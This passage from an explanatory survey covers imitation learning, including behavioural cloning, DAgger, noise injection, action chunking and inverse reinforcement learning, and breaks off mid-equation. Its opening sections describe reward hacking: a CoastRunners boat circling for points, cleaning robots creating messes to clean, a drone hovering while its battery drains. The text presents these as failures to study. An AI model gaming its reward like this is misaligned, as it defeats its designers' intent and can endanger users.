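# Learning from demonstrations as an alternative to hand-written rewards: the methods of about 2017, what they achieved and where they failed

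## Why hand-written rewards fail, and what a demonstration offers instead

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each step. Training adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. Someone has to write the rule that produces these numbers, and the rule often fails to capture what that person wanted. Learning from demonstrations is a family of methods in which people show the agent the task by doing it. The agent learns from recordings of a driver, a game player or a robot's operator, either instead of a hand-written reward or alongside one. The idea goes back at least to the 1980s. Researchers returned to it around 2017, when agents had become so good at collecting reward that mistakes in the reward rules became visible.

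Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described the best-known mistake of this kind in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI had been training agents on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players understand that the point is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game's score counts targets hit along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect racing well enough and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

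The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass so that they had just reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

Clark and Amodei put learning from demonstrations first among the possible remedies. They reasoned that nearly every human player tries to complete the course, so an agent that learned to imitate human players would try to complete it too. They reported no experiment testing this prediction on the game. How far it holds depends on what the agent does with the demonstrations.

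### The basic terms, on the boat

These definitions follow *Part 1*, the opening chapter of OpenAI's tutorial on reinforcement learning. A state is the situation at one moment, which in CoastRunners includes the boat's position and speed, where the other boats are, and which targets are standing. An action is something the agent can do in that state, such as steering left. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the agent picks an action in each state. Following a policy produces a sequence of states and actions called a trajectory, which could be one full race or ten minutes of circling in a lagoon. The reward function assigns a number at each step, and in CoastRunners it gives points for hitting targets.

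The agent tries to maximize the return, the sum of rewards over time. Most algorithms use a discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number slightly below 1, so that a reward now counts for more than the same reward later and an endless sum stays finite. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return if the agent takes that action and then follows its policy. An agent that has learned accurate Q-values for the best possible policy can act optimally just by taking the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

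Suppose, using invented numbers, that each target is worth 1 point, γ is 0.99, and the boat hits a target every ten steps on either route. The boat must choose at the start whether to race or turn into the lagoon, and it cannot switch later. Racing past 20 targets, after which the game ends, has a discounted return of about 9.1, while circling in the lagoon forever has a return of about 10.5. Turning into the lagoon therefore has the higher Q-value, and an agent that has learned its Q-values correctly will do it. The designer could add a bonus for crossing the finish line, but with these numbers it would have to exceed 10 points, and the designer would have to know about the lagoon before setting the bonus.

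### Why rewards are hard to write

Clark and Amodei argued that designers fall back on "imperfect but easily measured proxies" because it is often difficult or infeasible to capture exactly what they want. Russell and Norvig (1995) had already warned, in a footnote to their standard textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, against measuring a cleaning agent by the dirt it cleans up, since a clever one will bring in a load of dirt each morning, clean it up quickly and get a good score. The owner wants a clean floor, but the cleanliness of a floor is harder to determine than the weight of the dirt.

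In a later edition's chapter, *Intelligent Agents*, the machine is a vacuum cleaner on an eight-hour shift that cleans up the dirt, dumps it all on the floor and cleans it up again. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) restated the example in terms of a reward function. If the reward is for the act of cleaning, the optimal policy is to dump and clean the same dirt repeatedly. As with the circling boat, the agent is rewarded for an event that it can make happen again.

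Russell and Norvig suggest rewarding the state of the floor instead, say with one point for each clean square at each time step, perhaps with a penalty for electricity and noise. Their general rule is to reward what one wants in the environment rather than how one thinks the agent should behave. This is good advice, and it removes the incentive to dump dirt, but they admit that it leaves some of the owner's preferences unspecified. Two cleaners can reach the same average cleanliness, one by being mediocre all day and the other by working hard and taking long breaks, and the owner may well prefer one of them. Someone also still has to measure how many squares are clean.

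*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a survey of ways in which AI systems might cause accidents, gave this failure its current name, reward hacking. In reward hacking, the objective as written has an easy solution that formally maximises it but defeats the designer's intent. The paper's running example is an office-cleaning robot. If the robot earns reward for seeing no messes, it can close its eyes. If it earns reward for cleaning, it can create messes to clean up. If the designer notices that a robot which cleans well also uses a lot of bleach, and rewards it for using bleach, it can pour the bleach down the drain. Bleach use indicates cleanliness only as long as nobody is optimising for bleach use, which is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

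Amodei and colleagues argued that these failures have common causes, in reply to the objection that they are individual designers' mistakes and can be fixed by choosing better rewards. For example, a robot can check the state of an office only through imperfect sensors, so any reward it can compute is a partial measure. There is also a practical difficulty. Rewarding only the final outcome, such as the boat finishing the race, is faithful to the goal, but an agent that begins by acting at random may hardly ever reach that outcome, and then it has nothing to learn from. Designers therefore add shaping rewards, which are given for steps along the way. DeepMind (2020) classed the boat's targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy, although OpenAI's account mentions no separate reward for finishing, so strictly there was no outcome reward for the targets to supplement. Shaping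 can leave the optimal policy unchanged, but it has to take a special form in which the added rewards cancel out when the agent goes round in a loop.

How common are safe proxies? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made the question precise. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of a policy π under the true reward and J₂(π) for its expected return under the proxy. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

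J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

that is, if moving from π′ to π improves the proxy and makes things worse in truth. Their small example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that pays 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and ignores the kitchen is safe, since no choice of rooms scores better on it while being truly worse. A proxy that pays only for the attic is hackable: it ranks the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together, which the owner would rank the other way. Paying equally for all three rooms sounds safer still. Yet if the owner values them at 1, 1.5 and 3, that proxy prefers the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5) to the kitchen alone (worth 3).

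Skalse and colleagues show that, across all policies that may choose actions at random, a proxy and a true reward can be unhackable only if one of the two is constant, meaning that it does not distinguish between policies. Their definition is strict, as they concede. A proxy counts as hackable if optimising it could ever lower the true reward, so a hackable proxy may do no harm in practice, particularly under light optimisation. Experiments suggest that harm is nevertheless common. They cite a study in which Pan and colleagues built proxies by hand for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. The problem persists in newer systems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats it as a daily practical issue and gives examples such as a drone that earns its coverage reward by hovering near users while its battery drains dangerously.

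### Three things to do with a demonstration

A demonstration can contain information that the designer of a reward did not think to write down. Amodei and colleagues imagine a robot that must move a box across a room with a vase in the way. The designer can penalise breaking the vase, but the robot could damage many other things, and no one can list them all. A person carrying the box walks round whatever is there. Similarly, a recording of someone racing in CoastRunners shows a boat that stays on the track and mostly avoids fires. An agent can use such a recording in three different ways.

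An agent can learn from a demonstration by copying the actions. The recording pairs each state with the action the demonstrator took, and the agent learns to predict the action from the state, as an image classifier learns to predict labels from images. Training uses no reward, so the agent has none to hack. The designer still cares about the return, though. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, define the imitation gap as the demonstrator's expected return minus the learner's, under a reward function that the learner never sees. Predicting actions well is itself an imperfect proxy for closing that gap, because small errors can lead the agent into situations that the recordings do not cover.

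The agent can instead infer the reward. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain the demonstrator's behaviour, then trains a policy on it. The inferred reward depends on how well the algorithm assumes the demonstrator plays. In the boat game, human players hit targets too, but they complete laps rather than staying in the lagoon. If they are playing close to their best by their own standards, they must want more than targets, and the algorithm should infer that finishing matters. But if they never noticed the lagoon, the same laps fit a person who wants points and is not very good at getting them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the standard methods assume an optimal or nearly optimal demonstrator. They add that efficient behaviour can be poor teaching. For example, somebody who makes coffee quickly never shows the robot where the backup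 supplies are.

An inferred reward is also still a proxy. Amodei and colleagues saw some protection in learning a reward from trajectories in advance and then fixing it, because the agent cannot influence a fixed reward, but nobody can correct it during training either. Skalse and colleagues conclude that rewards learned this way are perhaps best treated as aids to learning a policy, rather than as specifications to optimise. The same caution applies to the rival approach in *Learning from human preferences* (Amodei, Christiano and Ray, 2017), where people judge which of two behaviours is better. Rewards learned from human feedback avoid the most obvious errors but can still be hacked, according to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022).

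The remaining use of demonstrations is to help an agent that still has a hand-written reward. The agent starts from the demonstrated behaviour instead of having to find good behaviour by chance, and then improves through reinforcement learning on that reward. This reduces the need for shaping, since a designer can use a sparser and more faithful reward if the agent has seen the goal reached. But demonstrations used this way do not correct a wrong reward. A boat that started from human laps and then trained on the CoastRunners score would still gain by moving to the lagoon, where the score is 20 percent higher than the human players'. So Clark and Amodei's prediction applies only to copying, and to inferring the reward if the assumption about the players holds.

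These uses also differ in what they require during training.

| Use of the demonstration | Hand-written reward | Recorded demonstrations | Practice in the environment | Demonstrator who answers questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the actions, from recordings | Not needed | Yes | No | No |
| Copy the actions, with questions during training | Not needed | Optional | Yes | Yes |
| Infer the reward | Not needed | Yes | Yes, or a known model of it | No |
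| Help an agent that has a reward | Needed | Yes | Yes | In some versions |

Copying from recordings takes the fewest resources, and it is the only option for some tasks, such as driving on public roads, where it would be dangerous for a half-trained car to practise. Inference needs practice because the agent has to compare its own behaviour with the demonstrator's, and recordings of the demonstrator don't show how the agent behaves. Questioning requires the most work from people, because the demonstrator has to say what he or she would have done in the situations that the agent's own actions led to.

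It is still unclear whether the demonstrator's answers are worth that trouble. The classical argument for them is that they teach the agent to recover from its own mistakes. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) weaken this argument by citing a 2024 result that the apparent advantage of questioning over plain copying disappears when the learner's network can represent the demonstrator's policy accurately. They do find an advantage when the network is too small to represent that policy but can still represent the demonstrator's Q-values. They prove that such a learner can imitate well if it can question the demonstrator, but in general not from recordings alone. In their simulated control tasks, where the demonstrator was itself a network, their method beat both plain copying and an older questioning method, and its lead was largest when the learner's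 network was much smaller than the demonstrator's.

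## Copying a driver's actions: compounding errors and DAgger

Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning on recordings to train a policy to copy a demonstrator's actions. If the action is a number, such as a steering angle, the learning algorithm usually minimises the average squared difference between the predicted and demonstrated actions. If the action is a choice between buttons, it usually maximises the probability that the policy assigns to the demonstrator's choices.

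Much of the trouble with imitation arises because, unlike in most supervised learning, the model's outputs affect its later inputs. When a driving policy steers slightly wrong, the next camera image shows the road from a slightly wrong place, whereas an image classifier that mislabels a photograph still receives the same next photograph.

### Teaching a car to recover

Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University ran into this problem in the late 1980s, when he built ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevy van. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) describes a first version that learned from 1,200 artificial pictures of roads instead of copying a human driver. A program drew the pictures and paired each with the turn that would bring the van back to the road's centre. The trained network drove the van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through a wood. Pomerleau hoped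 to train on a human driver next, but he already saw that examples of accurate driving would not be enough, because the network also had to learn how to return to the centre of the road after a mistake.

In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, from about 1990, Pomerleau had a person drive a van at about 4 miles per hour for five minutes while a neural network learned to predict the steering from a 30 × 32 pixel image. A competent driver stays in the middle of the road, and so never demonstrates how to get back to it. Software therefore shifted each camera image sideways, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of 25 centimetres, and corrected the driver's steering direction for each shift. Each recorded frame became 15 examples, most of which showed the van out of position and the steering needed to correct it.

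Pomerleau also had to stop the network from forgetting how to take curves during long straight stretches, when nearly every new example taught it to go straight. He kept a store of 200 road scenes and replaced 15 at each update. Ten of the scenes removed were those the network already predicted best, and five were chosen at random so that the driver's occasional mistakes would not accumulate in the store. Networks trained this way drove the van for up to half a mile at its top speed of 20 miles per hour, on roads ranging from a dirt track to a two-lane highway.

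Twenty-five years later NVIDIA repeated the experiment with far more data and computing power. For *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues recorded about 72 hours of ordinary driving and trained a network with 250,000 parameters to turn camera images into steering commands. They mounted three cameras behind the windscreen. The left and right cameras showed what the road would look like if the car were off-centre, and software simulated other shifts and rotations by assuming that the ground was flat. The team labelled each altered image with a steering command that would return the car to its proper position and heading within two seconds. In the test drives the network used only the centre camera.

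On a typical drive in New Jersey, the network steered about 98 percent of the time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road into another. It also drove ten miles of a multi-lane highway without any intervention. In their simulator, Bojarski and colleagues counted six seconds of human control for every intervention. If interventions on the road took as long, a person took over about once every five minutes. This is impressive for a network that learned from steering angles alone, but the car was still far from driverless.

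The driver never drifted to the edge of the road, so Pomerleau and NVIDIA both created training examples of recovery themselves, using geometry to calculate the correct steering. This is possible for lane-keeping because the right correction is known in advance. Nobody has a similar formula for most tasks, including most video games.

### How small mistakes add up

How bad can drifting get if the learner has no lessons in recovery? The standard answer is a theorem that Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell proved in 2010, and which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, took as their starting point. Suppose a task lasts T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. Write J(π) for the expected total cost of a policy π, so that lower is better, and π* for the expert's policy. Let ε be the probability that the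 learner chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

The argument is short if the expert always acts the same way in the same state. Until its first mistake, the learner is in exactly the states the expert would have reached, so the chance that its first mistake comes at step t is at most εₜ, its error rate on the expert's states at that step. After the mistake, it may reach states the demonstrations never covered, where its error rate could be anything. In the worst case it has a loss of 1 at every remaining step, for a total of at most T. Summing T·εₜ over all the steps gives T²ε, with two factors of T because the first mistake can come at any of T steps and can ruin up to T steps.

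Suppose a car makes a mistake with probability 0.001 at each step of a 1,000-step drive, and the first mistake puts it off the road for good. The chance that it has left the road by step t is 1 − 0.999ᵗ. Summing these chances over all 1,000 steps gives the average number of steps it spends off the road, which is about 368. If it instead got back on the road one step after every mistake, it would spend an average of 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 step off the road.

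On short drives the loss grows almost quadratically, from an average of 4.9 steps in a 100-step drive to 18.8 in a 200-step drive. By 1,000 steps the growth has slowed, because most cars have already left the road and none can lose more steps than the drive contains. The bound for a 1,000-step drive allows a loss of 1,000 steps, so it is loose here. But Ross and colleagues cite constructed problems in which the extra cost does grow as T²ε, so nobody can prove a better general rate from T and ε alone.

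### DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed to train the learner on the states that it visits itself. Their algorithm is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, and in its simplest form it works like this:

1. The expert performs the task, and the algorithm trains a first policy on the recording.
2. That policy performs the task, mistakes included.
3. The expert labels each state that the policy visited with the action that he or she would have taken there.
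4. The algorithm adds these labelled states to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a fixed number of rounds, and the algorithm keeps the policy that does best in validation.

In a variant, the expert's action replaces the learner's at a random fraction of the time steps in step 2, and this fraction shrinks each round. This keeps the early, poor policies from filling the dataset with situations that a better policy would never reach.

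The guarantee depends on how costly a single mistake is. Let u be the largest amount by which one wrong action can raise the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, DAgger finds a policy π̂ with

J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + O(1),

where ε_N is the average error of the best single policy on the states visited in all N rounds, and O(1) stands for a constant that doesn't grow with T. To see where uT comes from, imagine that the learner acts for the first t steps and the expert does the rest. Letting the learner act for one step longer changes one action. That costs nothing if the two agree and at most u if they don't. Going from a run that is all expert to a run that is all learner takes T such changes.

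If the expert can undo any mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant and the cost grows only in proportion to T. If a mistake is final, as in the example of the car that never gets back on the road, u can be as large as T and the bound is quadratic again. DAgger teaches recovery, so it can't help where recovery is impossible. ε_N can also be larger than ε, because it covers the states that poor early policies get into, and a simple policy may not fit those as well as it fits the expert's.

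Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, they used a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point, after which the game puts it back in the centre. A human expert supplied the steering. The learner updated its steering five times a second, using a linear function of the colours in a 25 × 19 pixel image. Each of the 20 rounds added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. Plain cloning did not improve as the human drove more laps, because the laps were all very similar and contained no recoveries. With SMILe, an earlier method that mixes many policies at random, the kart still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, it almost never fell off after five rounds, and never after 15.

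In Super Mario Bros. the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. It could simulate exactly what each button press would do, while the learner saw only features of the screen. Each run was scored by how far Mario got before dying, running out of time or finishing the stage, and stages were about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. DAgger reached 2,980, and 3,030 when the expert took some of the actions during the early rounds. Plain cloning stagnated here too, because the planner always jumped well before an obstacle and so the demonstrations never showed Mario standing right up against one. The cloned Mario would walk into an obstacle and stay there. Under DAgger the learner got stuck in the same places, but the planner labelled those states with actions that would free Mario, and later policies learned to escape.

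DAgger's gain was much smaller in a third test, in which the learner read handwritten words one letter at a time and used each prediction to help identify the next letter. Cloning recognised 83.6 percent of the letters and DAgger 85.5 percent. In this task a wrong prediction changes only a small part of the next input, so errors have little chance to compound.

DAgger's main drawback is the amount of the expert's time it takes. In Mario the expert was a planner, so labelling 5,000 states a round, or about 100,000 in all, took only some computing. In the kart game a person had to give five labels a second for 15 laps, or about 50 minutes. That is a manageable amount of time, but the person has to decide how to steer while the learner's steering moves the kart, a difficulty that Ross and colleagues do not discuss. People normally steer by feedback: they turn the wheel, see what happens, and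 turn it a little more or less. They can't do this when their wheel has no effect, so their labels may well be worse than their driving. Adversarial imitation, the subject of a later section, also makes the learner practise but needs no labels from the expert.

### Disturbing the demonstrator

Noise injection records how a demonstrator recovers from errors while the demonstrator stays in control. Software adds small random disturbances to the demonstrator's actions, so the vehicle or robot drifts and the demonstrator corrects it. The recording pairs each disturbed state with the action the demonstrator intended. DART, a well-known version that Laskey and colleagues introduced in 2017, adjusts the noise over several rounds.

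A later analysis suggests that adjusting the noise may be unnecessary. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved that noise of a fixed size, the same in every direction, is enough to prevent runaway errors in a broad class of control problems, provided that the expert can recover from moderate disturbances. The noise pushes the system in the directions that a learner's own mistakes would, so the demonstrator's corrections cover the states those mistakes would lead to.

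They also compared the methods on simulated robots. On a running two-legged robot, sufficiently strong noise did about as well as the more elaborate iterative methods. On a humanoid robot, noise injection did better than both DAgger and DART. Zhang and colleagues attribute DAgger's weaker result to the poor behaviour of its early policies, and DART's to noise that the algorithm had shaped too aggressively. Noise injection therefore looks worthwhile wherever someone can safely disturb the demonstrator, which would be hard to do in traffic.

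### Copying the wrong cue

A learner can also fail by mistaking what caused the demonstrator's actions. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine called this causal confusion in 2019. In their example, a car's dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The light is on during nearly every moment of braking in the recordings, so a learner can predict braking very well by looking at the light and ignoring pedestrians. When the learner drives, it never starts to brake, because the light comes on only after braking begins. The extra information from the dashboard lowers the learner's error on the recordings but makes it a worse driver.

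Pomerleau had guarded against a similar shortcut in 1989. Besides steering, the first ALVINN predicted whether the road was lighter or darker than its surroundings, and while driving it received its previous lighter-or-darker prediction as an input. The correct prediction hardly ever changes from one image to the next, so the network could have done well in training just by repeating that input. Pomerleau set the input to random values early in training so that the network had to use the image of the road.

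More recordings of the same kind don't fix causal confusion, because the light comes on with the brake in all of them. DAgger can fix it by asking the expert to label the states the learner reaches. When the learner drives towards a pedestrian with the light off, the expert labels that state "brake", so the light no longer reliably predicts braking.

### Does the cost really grow with the square of the length?

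For more than a decade, the T²ε bound was the usual argument against plain cloning. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the bound, though correct, is misleading for many of the policies that people train. The bound takes the error rate ε as given, whereas Foster and colleagues asked how the final cost depends on n, the number of complete demonstrations the learner receives.

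Their key step is to count whole trajectories instead of single steps. Suppose that the expert is deterministic and that the learner picks from a finite set Π of policies, one of which is the expert's own. Take a candidate that would depart from the expert somewhere in one trajectory out of ten. The chance that it agrees with the expert throughout 100 recorded trajectories is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or less than one in 30,000. Unless Π contains a huge number of such candidates, a learner that fits the recordings will not end up with one. And a departure, however early, can cost at most R, the largest total reward that a trajectory can earn. Foster and colleagues turn this into a bound for cloning that maximises the logarithm of the probability of the expert's actions, the same objective that language models use. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's expected reward falls short of the expert's by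 at most

8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where |Π| is the number of policies in the set. The length T doesn't appear. If every step can earn up to 1, then R = T and the loss grows in proportion to the length, which is the rate that people had credited only to methods like DAgger.

In the driving example, an error rate of 0.001 per step means that 63 percent of 1,000-step drives contain at least one mistake. A learner that can represent the driver's policy and has seen a few dozen complete drives would very likely have a lower error rate. A longer drive gives the learner more chances to err, but each recording of a longer drive also contains more to learn from.

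Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by cloning trained agents in a simulated walking task and the Atari game Beam Rider, varying the length of each task. With rewards scaled to make the lengths comparable, the clone's shortfall did not grow with length, and in Beam Rider it shrank slightly. They also proved that no method can beat the linear rate in general, even one that can question the expert. A 2017 robot experiment, described later, is consistent with these results, since plain cloning matched DAgger at stacking blocks.

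However, the result holds only if the learner uses one network for all time steps, as is normal in practice, and the expert is deterministic. If the learner trains a separate policy for each step, the old gap between cloning and DAgger returns. If the expert sometimes acts at random, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the episode length, and in those worst cases querying the expert doesn't help either.

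The condition that the learner can represent the expert's policy probably matters most for interpreting the 2011 experiments. A linear function of a tiny image can hardly reproduce a person's steering, and a learner given only screen features lacks some of the information available to the Mario planner. Extra demonstrations could not have fixed either problem. DAgger's large gains may therefore be due in large part to the weak learners of the time, and they are poor evidence of how a large network would have performed if trained on the same recordings.

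### Steering angles and robot arms

The trajectory-counting argument requires the learner to match the expert's action exactly. That is realistic for button presses, but a predicted steering angle is always a little off. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed control problems in which a cloned policy's error provably grows exponentially with the length of the task, which is far worse than quadratic growth. This happens even though the systems are stable, meaning that the effect of any single push dies away exponentially fast.

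Errors can grow rapidly even in a system that settles down on its own. The proof uses two possible systems that the learner can't tell apart from the demonstrations. In each system the expert's corrections keep it steady, but the same corrections would destabilise the other. A policy that did nothing would be safe in both but would imitate the expert badly. A policy that imitates well must destabilise one of them, and from then on each of its corrections enlarges the next error. In a simulation of such a system, all the learned policies eventually strayed further than a policy that did nothing.

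The theorem is about the worst case, and Foster and colleagues found no growth in the walking task even though it also has continuous actions. The theorem also covers only policies that respond smoothly to the current state alone, with either no randomness or the same randomness in every state. If the system is unstable, however, no method that learns only from the expert's ordinary recordings can avoid exponential growth, whatever policy it uses. Simchowitz and colleagues find that plain cloning works if the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out, which is a reason to expect noise injection to help.

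The theorem does not cover most current robot policies because they use action chunking, in which the policy predicts a sequence of actions from one observation and carries out several of them before observing again. Zhang and colleagues proved that sufficiently long chunks prevent exponential growth if the system is stable without any feedback from the policy. Roughly, they assume that when the same actions are applied from two states a distance d apart, the gap after t steps is at most Cρᵗd, for some constants C and ρ < 1. An error then fades during the chunk, before the policy can respond in a way that enlarges it. Robot arms that accept target positions often meet this assumption because a low-level controller keeps pulling the arm towards the target.

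A popular explanation of why chunking helps comes from the older theory. A policy that decides only every k steps makes T/k decisions over T steps, so it has fewer chances to go wrong. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* with what they call a delayed policy, which makes a new decision at every step but bases it on what the robot saw several steps earlier. It makes as many decisions as an ordinary policy, so if chunking helps by reducing the number of decisions, the delayed policy should do no better than the ordinary one. The table gives some of their success rates, in percent, on simulated tasks with human demonstrations. The last column is for a policy that picks its delay at random at each step.

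| Tasks | One action at a time | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 tasks) | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Libero-10 (10 tasks) | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Robomimic Can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

On the Libero tasks, acting on old information works about as well as chunking, or better, so making fewer decisions can't be the main reason chunking helps. Lazzati and colleagues offer two other explanations. The first is that errors have had less time to accumulate before an earlier observation, so it looks more like the demonstrations. The second is that people pause. A demonstrator opening a drawer, for example, stops at the handle for several steps before pulling, although nothing in view changes. A policy that sees only the present can't tell how long it has waited, whereas a chunk or a delay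 can reproduce the pause. A policy given its whole history could tell, but Lazzati and colleagues report that such policies usually do very poorly, which they attribute to a shortage of data. Causal confusion could be another reason.

In delicate work such as Tool Hang, a fixed delay recovers only about half of the gain from chunking, and random delays recover most of the rest. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that a chunking policy has in effect learned many predictors, one for each delay, and benefits from combining them, just as an ensemble of models often outperforms its individual members.

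In their theory, the worst-case cost of acting one step at a time grows as 2ᵀε for a general class of smooth systems, and chunks or delays of k steps reduce this to (k+1)^(T/k) ε. If the robot goes to whatever position the policy commands, which is a common kind of robot control, the cost grows at the earlier quadratic rate, T²ε, and chunks or delays reduce it to T²ε/k.

Real tasks may not have the stability that Zhang and colleagues assume. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested for it on twelve simulated manipulation tasks. He added a small error to one action, about the size of a trained policy's typical error, and tracked whether the gap from an undisturbed run grew or shrank over the next steps. He did this both with the rest of the chunk executed without feedback and with the policy replanning at every step. In most states he could not establish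 a clear trend. Where he could, the gap grew more often than it shrank, and replanning seldom made a growing gap clearly shrink.

This is a preprint by a single researcher, and it left most states unresolved, so it doesn't show that the tasks are unstable. But it is evidence against the idea that the robot's own dynamics reliably damp out mistakes, and equally against the idea that a cloned policy will correct them if it gets new observations often enough. Goyal recommends training policies explicitly on the deviations they will have to recover from, as Pomerleau did with his shifted pictures of the road.

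## Inferring the driver's reward: inverse reinforcement learning on a simulated highway

A cloned driver has learned to steer in situations like those in its recordings, but what it learned may help little on a road with an extra lane or in heavier traffic. A person who watched the same recordings would notice what the recorded driver was trying to do, such as keep right and stay clear of other cars, and could do the same on any road. Inverse reinforcement learning aims to give a program this ability by inferring the recorded driver's reward.

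Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, noted that reinforcement learning rests on the assumption that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". If so, the reward is the natural thing to learn from a demonstration. Their main example was highway driving. They could drive competently, but did not believe they could specify how to weigh a safe following distance against a reasonable speed or a slight preference for the middle lane. They added that a driver's true reward may be "personal happiness", which nobody knows how to compute from the positions of the cars.

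### Which rewards explain a policy?

Stuart Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in 1998. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out exactly which rewards make a given policy optimal.

Suppose that there are finitely many states, that the reward depends only on the state, and that the observer knows the whole policy and how the environment works. Number the actions in each state so that the demonstrator's choice is always a₁. Let P_a be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under action a, and let R be the list of rewards. The expected return from each state under the policy is then V = (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

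(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

in every state. In words, no other action leads to better next states on average. The reward of the current state drops out, as Oh, in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, shows in a short proof, because the agent collects it whichever action it takes.

Suppose a driver on a two-lane road can pick either lane at each step and always picks the right-hand one. Let r be the reward for being in the right-hand lane and l the reward for being in the left. Whichever lane the driver picks now, they will be in the right-hand lane from the next step onwards, so picking it now is better by r − l, and the condition reduces to r ≥ l. Infinitely many rewards satisfy this, including r = l = 0, which makes every policy optimal, even always picking the left lane. In any environment, setting R to zero makes the left side of the inequality zero, so the behaviour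 can always be explained by a person having no preferences.

Ng and Russell therefore chose, from the valid rewards, the one that best separates the observed policy from its alternatives. Their algorithm adds up, over all states, the difference in expected return between the demonstrator's action and the next best action. It maximises this sum minus λ times the total size of the rewards, while keeping each reward between −R_max and R_max. Linear programming solves this quickly. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, the λ penalty favours simple explanations, in which only a few states have a nonzero reward.

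On the two-lane road with R_max = 1, the quantity to maximise is 2(r − l) − λ(|r| + |l|). If λ is below 2, the solution is r = 1 and l = −1, and if λ is above 2, it is zero for both lanes. So the rule assigns this driver either the most extreme preference the limits allow or none, although a mild preference would fit the driving equally well. Ng and Russell presented the rule as a natural heuristic, and it does not guarantee that the chosen reward is the demonstrator's own.

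### Matching what the expert experiences

Abbeel and Ng found a way to learn good behaviour without determining the true reward. They assumed that the designer can list k features of a state, each a number between 0 and 1, such as whether the car is in the right lane or has just hit another car. They also assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of these features, R*(s) = w*·φ(s), where φ(s) is the list of features and w* is a list of unknown weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1.

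The feature expectations of a policy π are the discounted totals of each feature that the policy accumulates on average:

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …].

For a car, the feature expectations μ(π) measure roughly how much time it spends in each lane and in collisions. The reward is a weighted sum of features, so the expected return of π is w*·μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same expected return, whatever the weights are.

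The learner can estimate the expert's feature expectations, μ_E, from recordings. It also needs a model or simulator of the environment and a reinforcement-learning algorithm that can find an optimal policy for any given reward. The method then works as follows:

1. Start with an arbitrary policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the largest possible margin t.
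3. If t is at most a chosen tolerance ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, find the optimal policy for the reward w·φ, add it to the list, and go back to step 2.

Each round looks for a reward under which the expert still has an advantage and then trains the learner to do well on that reward. When the loop ends, there is no set of weights for which the expert beats all the learner's policies by more than ε. The designer can look through the policies and pick a good one. Alternatively, the program can choose one at random at the start of each drive, with probabilities that bring the average feature expectations within ε of the expert's. For this mixture π̃,

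|w*·μ(π̃) − w*·μ_E| ≤ ‖w*‖ · ‖μ(π̃) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε,

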